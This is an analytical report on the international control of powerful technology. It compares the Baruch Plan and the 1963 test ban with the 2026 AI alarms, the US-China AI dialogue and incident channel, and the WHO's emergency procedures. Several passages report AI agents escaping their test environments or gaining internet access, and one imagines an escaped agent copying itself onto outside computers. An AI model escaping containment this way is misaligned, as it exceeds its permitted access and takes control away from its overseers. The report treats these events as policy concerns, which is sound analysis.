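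### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this offer developed. In March, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

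President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made the plan tougher. In his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, which might include atomic attack. A survey of Soviet resources would come first and the United States would give up its bombs last, so it could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, America's ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead.

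The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would consider how to check compliance only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history.

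The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan on December 31 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and neither would Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

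Both governments spoke of a common danger, and Gromyko's plan called violations a "crime against humanity". But neither leader seems to have been very frightened. Stalin had been committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and he thought he could catch up. Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. The Baruch Plan's failure therefore doesn't show what happens when both leaders accept that a danger is shared.

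Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet atomic plants. A smaller bargain might have had better prospects, though a proposal the Soviet Union made in 1947 also failed. A scientific adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), compared that proposal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

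### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the sites and invade. He chose a naval blockade instead. The Americans didn't know that Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against an invasion.

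Both leaders came close to losing control of events. On October 27 Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

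During the crisis, diplomats needed hours to encode, send and translate messages, and Khrushchev had his final decision read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In a speech that month, Kennedy told Americans that they and the Soviets breathed the same air and were all mortal. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did too.

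In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, ending negotiations begun in 1958. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Khrushchev had offered two or three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven.

### Why one effort failed and the other succeeded

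| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hotline and test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Balance of forces** | Only the United States had the bomb | The United States was far ahead, but each side could devastate the other |
| **Verification** | Required intrusive access to Soviet territory | Each side could detect banned tests from outside |
| **Frightening event** | American bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities | Both leaders had nearly stumbled into nuclear war |
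| **Leaders and hawks** | Truman let Baruch toughen the plan | Kennedy overruled his generals, then won their support for the treaty |
| **What each side gave up** | Control over an entire industry | Very little for the hotline, some kinds of test for the treaty |

The two sides didn't need equal arsenals. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had about 3,000. But even a few dozen Soviet missiles could have killed millions of Americans, so a large lead no longer meant safety. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the nonproliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

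The 1963 test ban provides the clearest evidence about verification. The same leaders, with the same memories of the Cuban missile crisis, agreed to ban the tests they could monitor from outside but failed to ban underground tests, which they couldn't monitor without inspectors. So fear alone wasn't enough to produce a complete ban. But weapons designers in both countries also wanted to keep testing, and the exception for underground tests suited them.

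The bombing of Hiroshima was more horrifying than anything that happened in the Cuban missile crisis, yet it made Stalin speed up his bomb program. Moscow took it as a signal to race because it showed what a rival could do with a weapon the Soviet Union lacked. The Cuban crisis was closer to a signal of shared danger, since either leader could have died because of a mistake by his own forces. Even so, some officials drew a competitive lesson from it. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again.

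The leaders' control over their hawks also mattered, but only because the leaders wanted limits. Stalin had complete control and didn't use it for restraint. Kennedy secured the generals' support for the treaty partly by promising a vigorous program of underground tests. The competition continued, much of it through these tests. The United States conducted about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew to about 40,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

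It is hard to say how much Kennedy's language contributed. Protests against fallout had been growing for years, and both governments wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China and had more reason to improve relations with Washington. A scholar who thinks restraint follows from the balance of power could explain the restraint of 1963 without mentioning the speech. A defender of Sears could reply that the two sides were already vulnerable to each other before the crisis, and that their leaders acted on it only after they had felt the danger themselves.

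### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In 2024 Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, used Sears's work to criticize Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. Futerman argued that the essay was helping to create the race Aschenbrenner claimed to predict, and that it would make a pause or an international project harder to achieve.

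He also doubted that the United States would ever use its lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hoped. To slow down, officials who had spent years saying that the nation's survival depended on winning would have to abandon that belief at the tensest moment of the competition. They might not even know they were ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and Americans believed in the missile gap when they had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

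Aschenbrenner also thought that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Futerman argued that, if so, a rival that saw superintelligence coming would have a strong reason to attack first. That danger could help negotiations, because neither country has superintelligence yet and neither can be sure of winning. In 1946, by contrast, the United States already had the bomb.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) developed this into a broader argument against racing. They accept two assumptions that might motivate a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They conclude that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. On this argument, even a government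 that cares only about its own survival, and not about humanity, would have reason to stop.

Futerman's readers raised several objections to his original critique:

- **A lead might buy safety.** Aschenbrenner thought researchers could solve alignment within months if they had a comfortable lead. On that assumption, a lead of a year or two would leave time for an extra six months of safety work, and one of a month or two would not.
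- **The argument was partly circular.** Futerman had written that failed macrosecuritization was dangerous by definition. A reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and Futerman conceded that he had put it badly. He still had to show that talk of national security causes the failures, which depends on Sears's disputed cases.
- **The alternative was unrealistic.** Some readers thought that only national security officials had enough influence with a Republican government to get anything done. Futerman answered that pessimism about one strategy doesn't justify another with a very poor record.
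- **Governments might treat AI as a security matter anyway.** Its military and economic value gives them reasons to do so, whatever essayists write.

Events have weakened one of Futerman's arguments. He suggested AGI might be so expensive that only a government convinced of an emergency would pay for it, in which case calmer language would delay it. But the big American technology companies are already spending vast sums on AI, mostly to compete with each other. His doubts about whether a leader would slow down have held up better, given the Trump administration's talk of dominance.

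### Who speaks for humanity?

Calling for humanity's protection doesn't guarantee restraint. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war, as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener who said Russell went further in a speech, arguing that a war between two nuclear powers would be far worse than either world war, so the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. A state could use the same reasoning to justify attacking a rival's data centers in humanity's name.

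Responding to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that people have often used "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence while excluding some groups from both. No neutral body decides what humanity needs, so powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry also warn against treating every remote risk as an emergency. Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using catastrophic technologies. Such measures could erode ordinary politics everywhere.

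This objection applies to the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented on behalf of the world while preserving its own advantage for as long as possible. China could suspect the same of an American proposal to limit the most advanced AI. Sears himself wondered who gets to define humanity and for what purpose, and he thought his own work had glossed over differences between communities. A proposal that restricted the proposing country first would be easier to believe, but it would be harder to win support for at home.

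### How far do nuclear weapons resemble AI?

AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, depend on fast-moving science, and have led some experts to fear for humanity's survival. But Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between them, most of which make limits on AI look harder to achieve.

- **Vulnerability:** Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little. AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, so mutual vulnerability may not make a lead worthless.
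- **Verification:** Other countries can detect a nuclear test from a distance, and uranium is easier to control than software.
- **Fear:** Everyone could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the accident risks of AI seemed subtle or fantastic by comparison.
- **Control:** Governments owned the early nuclear programs. Companies develop most AI, so a leader who wants restraint has to overrule investors as well as generals.

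Some researchers have looked for an AI equivalent of nuclear deterrence. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage its rival's AI infrastructure if the rival tried to achieve dominance through superintelligence. The threat of sabotage might discourage such attempts, but a government would have to recognize an attempt in time and stop it without starting a war.

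Governments also disagree about what they would limit. In 1946 both sides knew what an atomic bomb was. If Guo and Zhang are right that governments mean different things by AI "safety", officials could all agree that AI is dangerous and still not agree on what to ban.

A few differences from 1946 favor cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and that their interests conflict less. Many of the chips that AI needs are in large data centers, which are easier to find than software.

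An agreement may become harder to reach over time, however. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's ideas, argues that dangerous technologies can become entrenched. According to its author's summary, people disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the weapons would have been easiest to give up, and by the time people agreed, whole defense policies depended on them. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant and beyond their control. AI could become entrenched in the same way if the chance of disaster in any single year seems small and the profits keep growing.

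The nuclear record therefore can't show how likely an AI agreement is. Zaidi and Dafoe treat their case as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. Hatz argues that such comparisons can still be useful because they show which approaches are unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison between 1946 and 1963 suggests starting with limits that each side can check for itself, or with ways to talk during an accident. The US-China channel for AI incidents that came up in the 2026 talks is closer to the hotline than to the Baruch Plan.

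## How did governments respond to the AI alarms of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said that the most advanced models were improving too fast, and the presidents of the United States and China met twice. The DeepSeek shock had shown how Americans react to a rival's success. The 2026 alarms are closer to a test of how governments react to a warning of danger, because they were about American products and came from the people who make them. Their effect is hard to isolate, though, because the most prominent warning also called for tighter controls on China, and the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI.

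### The warnings

Some of the alarm came from the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. One of OpenAI's agents reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 3, Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, argued that such events made regular contact between the United States and China more vital. That month, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, cited rogue AI incidents as a reason for the two governments to discuss how people might lose control of advanced models.

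On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No government ordered these pauses, and they applied only to OpenAI.

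An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks. One of the company's top safety researchers estimated a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

The warning that drew the most attention was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on September 12. Amodei had long argued that a careful company could succeed commercially and push its competitors to be careful too. He now thought this wasn't enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take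 similar steps.

Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which he called a significant national security risk. He asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The next day he told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too.

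Amodei's essay therefore both warned of AI's dangers and argued for competing with China. The two parts fit together much as they do in Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a lead allows time for caution, and they run the same risk of making China more hostile. Amodei had already opposed chip sales to China in 2025, but the new alarm gave him a larger audience for that position.

On September 23 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and other industry leaders briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. The United States and China are both members of the Council, and each can veto its decisions. The meeting presented AI as a matter of international security, but the Council doesn't seem to have adopted any measure afterwards.

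### Washington's first answer

American leaders responded to the call for a slowdown by talking about China. On September 13, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who raised scenarios that wouldn't happen, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He told reporters in Ireland that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

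Two days after Trump's remarks, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they created but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

These replies look like the mechanism in which people turn a danger signal into a race signal, but Trump didn't conclude from the warnings that AI was more powerful than he had thought. He dismissed the danger and repeated what his administration had said since at least the AI Action Plan of 2025. In securitization theory's terms, Amodei made a securitizing move and Trump, the most powerful member of his audience, rejected it. The race with China gave officials a reason to reject it, and they would probably have had that reason whatever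 Amodei had written about chips.

Altman wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, even though his own company had invoked competition with China throughout its submission to the Action Plan.

### How Chinese commentators understood the slowdown debate

Chinese state media treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also criticized the essay.

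The newspaper set out the argument more fully on September 16 in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quotes Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both wanted to contain China and disagreed only about how. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said a country that finds it hard to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down itself. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. As evidence that Americans were nervous, Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones.

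This reading is partly accurate, because Amodei did ask for measures against Chinese companies. The claim that both American camps wanted the same thing is weaker. A slowdown that China didn't join would shrink the American lead, so it would be an odd way to contain China. OpenAI's pauses, though short, also counted against Ma's prediction. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) gave a better reason to doubt the companies, which was that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares publicly.

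A more careful version of the suspicion appeared in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Its title compares the slowdown debate to the feast at Hongmen, a famous trap in Chinese history. The commentary gives each company a separate motive:

- **Anthropic** wanted to turn its strength in safety into a standard for the whole industry.
- **OpenAI** needed time to earn back what it had spent.
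- **Musk** wanted his own AI company, xAI, to catch up.

A joint slowdown would pose a dilemma for China because it would require model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspectors. If these followed American practices, they would limit how fast China could catch up, but if China refused to take part, others could accuse it of rejecting responsibility for safety.

The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, and American good intentions wouldn't remove it. Inspections always reveal something, and the country that designs them can choose what they reveal. But the commentary doesn't explain how anyone could slow AI safely without some way of checking. It is also easier to find a motive for each company than to show that the motive decided what the company did.

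Asked about the slowdown on September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized fearmongering and "vicious competition", but he also called for joint work on AI that benefits everyone. In Global Times the same day, Chen quoted Chinese experts as saying that even the winner of a race couldn't escape the risks. The newspaper thus accepted that AI posed shared dangers while rejecting an American's proposal for dealing with them. However, newspapers that serve the state are poor evidence of what officials privately believe.

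This distrust matters because, in the race model, a warning has to persuade the laggard as well as the leader. If people in Beijing thought the warnings were a trick, they had little reason to change their estimate of the danger, and they might have become more suspicious of the United States.

### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping visited the United States from September 23 to 25, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The weekend before his visit, the eighth round of US-China trade consultations included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used those meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

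On September 24 Xi said people had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
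|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **What the channel covers** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so someone reading the American text literally might think the channel was only for systems that don't exist yet. Trump uses the term for all AI, so the practical difference is probably small. The texts are otherwise almost identical, so diplomats probably negotiated the wording together, and neither text defined an incident.

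The agreement also did not limit what either country could build. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because both also valued AI for global competition. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs on any subject. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, thought the working-level contacts could make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy between leaders would.

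On September 28, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. He answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### New chip controls

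On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. It had long restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in other countries' data centers. The new rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify who is using their computers, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk that buyers would pass chips on.

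Trump left for Asia the same day. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay. Tang's Associated Press report is the stronger source. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments.

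The rule did what Amodei had asked for in September, which makes it the best candidate for a competitive measure prompted by a warning about danger. But there are at least two other explanations. First, Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill to close the same loophole in 2025, and the House had passed it. Second, in the week before the rule, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. (Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, according to NPR.) Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which is the business the rule covers.

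The Nvidia affair explains the timing of the rule better than Amodei's essay does. The rule came two months after the essay but only a few days after the resignation. It may also have been written outside BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". If someone outside the bureau did write this one, it looks more like a quick political decision than routine administration. Either way, the department presented the rule as a way to keep existing restrictions from failing, and said nothing about AI escaping human control.

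### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Each position suited its speaker, because a country that is ahead has more to lose from common limits, while one slightly behind can look responsible by calling for cooperation without giving up much.

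The next day Bessent said the presidents had reached a more specific agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). This is the American account, though it fits what Xi said in public. The agreement Bessent described also extends one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

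Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps this promise. The parties to the 1963 nuclear test ban could detect banned tests from outside each other's territory, but nobody can tell from outside whether an officer approved an attack or a computer chose it. Bessent's wording is also open to dispute, because a government could say that a strike wasn't a major action, or that a person had been involved when that person merely pressed a button. The agreement may still help, because generals in both countries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and a public promise gives them another argument for doing so.

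In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while China tried to build its own. Within five days, the administration had restricted China's access to computing power, agreed with China on a principle for military AI, and cited the dangers of Chinese AI as a reason to stay ahead.

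### Did the November dialogue take place?

The public record doesn't make clear whether the two governments held the AI exchange they had scheduled for November. In a November 10 speech in New York, Bessent said they had launched a new dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) covers the same speech but describes a channel the governments still planned to set up. The topics Bessent listed were rapid warnings about serious incidents, ways to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, and human oversight.

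A week later the talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days after that, but the September texts seem to describe an exchange between officials rather than presidents. Neither government appears to have announced by December 5 that such an exchange had happened. The governments may have held it quietly, postponed it, or counted the Shenzhen discussion. "Launched" could also refer to the September agreement or to the talks during the trade consultations.

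### An emergency declared by a senator

On December 2 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He said it threatened jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and ultimately the "very future existence of the human race", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He wanted Congress to pass his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards were in place.

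Sanders's speech declaring AI a national emergency had no legal force, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare one, as Biden did over Chinese technology in 2023 and Trump did over energy in 2025. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that no vote followed the speech and that the bill hadn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders planned to bring it back in January, when Democrats would control both chambers after winning the November elections. Before the speech, *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described it as part of a political strategy built around human survival.

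Sanders used the language of emergency to ask for an ordinary law. A ban on superintelligence would be a drastic measure, but Congress would debate and pass it under its normal rules, so the Copenhagen School would probably call this politicization. He also named domestic opponents, urging Congress to stand up to the "Big Tech oligarchs" and their campaign money (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). An emergency with a domestic opponent gives the defense establishment less to do than one with a foreign opponent, so it may be less likely to contribute to a race between states.

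Part of the public was already receptive. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and reports that voters in November passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers. The votes are weaker evidence of fear for humanity, because people also object to data centers over electricity bills and land.

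In the first days after the speech, no prominent opponent seems to have answered Sanders by pointing to China. Few needed to, since his bill couldn't pass before January. Johnson had already cited China in September to argue against a moratorium, and opponents will probably do so again if the new Senate takes up the bill. Even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

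### What followed each alarm

The next table lists the alarms by date, with the measures that followed them. It includes the suspicions about Megaspeed for comparison, because they were an alarm about losing a lead. A measure that followed an alarm didn't necessarily result from it.

| Alarm | What was under threat | Cooperative or restraining measures | Competitive measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent incidents, from the summer** | Computer systems and human control of AI | OpenAI's pauses; possibly the US-China incident channel | None clearly connected |
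| **Amodei's essay, September 12** | Everyone, and American security if China pulls ahead | Promises by rival companies to slow down; possibly the incident channel | Possibly the chip rule of November 16 |
| **Security Council briefing, September 23** | International security | None apparent | None apparent |
| **Suspicions about Megaspeed, November** | The American lead in computing power | None | Probably the chip rule |
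| **Sanders's speech, December 2** | Humanity, jobs and democracy | None so far | None so far |

The alarm about the American lead seems to have produced a binding rule within days. The alarms about danger produced voluntary pauses and, at most, an agreement to talk. This fits the view that audiences accept claims about threats to national security more readily than claims about threats to humanity. But the Commerce Department could also extend its existing export controls, while no government had a comparable system for slowing AI down.

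Neither government announced a crash program in response to the alarms. One may not have been needed, since companies were already spending enormous sums, and a secret program would take longer to become public. Still, over these few months, the older rivalry explains the governments' behavior better than the idea that warnings of danger push governments into racing.

### Why did the two governments talk?

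Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, when Trump visited China, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), so the autumn alarms can't have prompted it. However, the Chinese statement from May doesn't mention a channel for incidents. That idea seems to have become a priority by September, after the reports about escaping agents and Amodei's essay. The alarms may therefore have influenced what the governments talked about.

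Trade may also explain the AI talks. The AI dialogue before the September summit took place within the trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it alongside economic business, and the treasury secretary, rather than a security official, spoke for the American side. At the summit, the two governments also extended their trade truce by two months, kept working on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and discussed American access to Chinese rare earths. Both wanted a friendly meeting, and an AI dialogue was an easy way to show progress. Neither had much reason to walk away from the AI talks after Shenzhen, because some important trade questions were still open and the presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

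But trade explains the friendly atmosphere better than it explains why officials chose AI safety as the subject. If they had needed something harmless to announce, they could have chosen AI in medicine or a student exchange, without including a channel for reporting failures. If AI safety had been used to bargain over trade, one might also expect Washington to have offered China more chips in return, but it did the opposite.

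China may have valued the talks mainly for steadying the relationship. Guo called them integral to a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that concerns great-power relations more than AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes a similar difference in earlier official AI talks. The Americans described open communication about AI risks as part of "responsibly managing competition", while the Chinese emphasized carrying out what the two leaders had agreed. Governments that cooperate for different reasons may disagree about what would justify ending the talks. A China that wanted stability might suspend them to protest against something unrelated, such as arms sales to Taiwan.

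Domestic politics could have mattered too. Many voters were worried about AI, but Trump had rejected calls to slow it down or regulate it. Talks with China let him show concern without restricting American companies. No official has said this was a motive, but it would help explain why an administration that publicly dismissed the danger on September 13 was negotiating a channel for AI incidents a week later. Bessent may also have taken the danger more seriously than Trump did.

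### What the channel still lacks

The two governments haven't said publicly what would count as an incident. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but "serious" is too vague to serve as a threshold. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that leaves its test environment for ten minutes and does no damage would qualify. Officials will ignore most warnings if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high may delay a warning until after the damage has spread.

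Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes points out. A deeper problem is that responsibility for AI is divided within both governments. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American bodies help oversee advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or negotiating with other countries about their risks. An executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating how well models can carry out cyberattacks, but the process is voluntary. In China, responsibility is similarly divided among internet regulators, ministries, security services and the military. The 1963 hotline connected two governments that controlled their own weapons, whereas an AI incident would probably begin inside a company, which would have to tell its government before the government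 could tell anyone else.

It is also unclear what either side would have to do after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's agent broke out of a test and began copying itself onto computers in Ohio. Beijing might send a warning, but the published texts don't say whether it would have to shut the model down, share technical details that could help stop it, or let American experts question the company. They also don't say whether Washington would promise not to use the warning as grounds for new sanctions. Without such a promise, China might prefer not to send one.

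A government that reports an escaped agent, even through a well-designed channel, also reveals that one of its companies has built an agent able to escape. The government that receives the warning might use it to protect its networks, or it might conclude that its own laboratories have fallen behind.

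## Could an international body declare an AI emergency without speeding up a race?

A country that reports a disease outbreak may lose tourists and trade, and honest warnings about AI can also harm those who give them. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its system for declaring health emergencies to work despite this risk, and several proposals for AI emergencies borrow from it.

### How the WHO raises an alarm

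The International Health Regulations set out the rights and duties of 196 countries when a disease threatens to cross borders, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They allow the WHO to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), defined as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The definition doesn't depend on who caused the event.

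The current procedure appears in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024):

- **Notification:** A country has 24 hours to tell the WHO once it has assessed an event as a possible PHEIC. The WHO can also follow up on reports from other sources, and the country then has 24 hours to respond.
- **Private assessment:** The WHO normally keeps the country's information from other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found evidence that local control is likely to fail.
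- **Consultation:** The director-general consults the country and asks an Emergency Committee of experts for advice. If the country still objects after 48 hours, the process continues without its agreement.
- **Declaration:** The director-general makes the final decision.
- **Temporary recommendations:** The director-general advises countries on what to do. They don't have to comply, and the advice expires after three months unless the WHO renews it.

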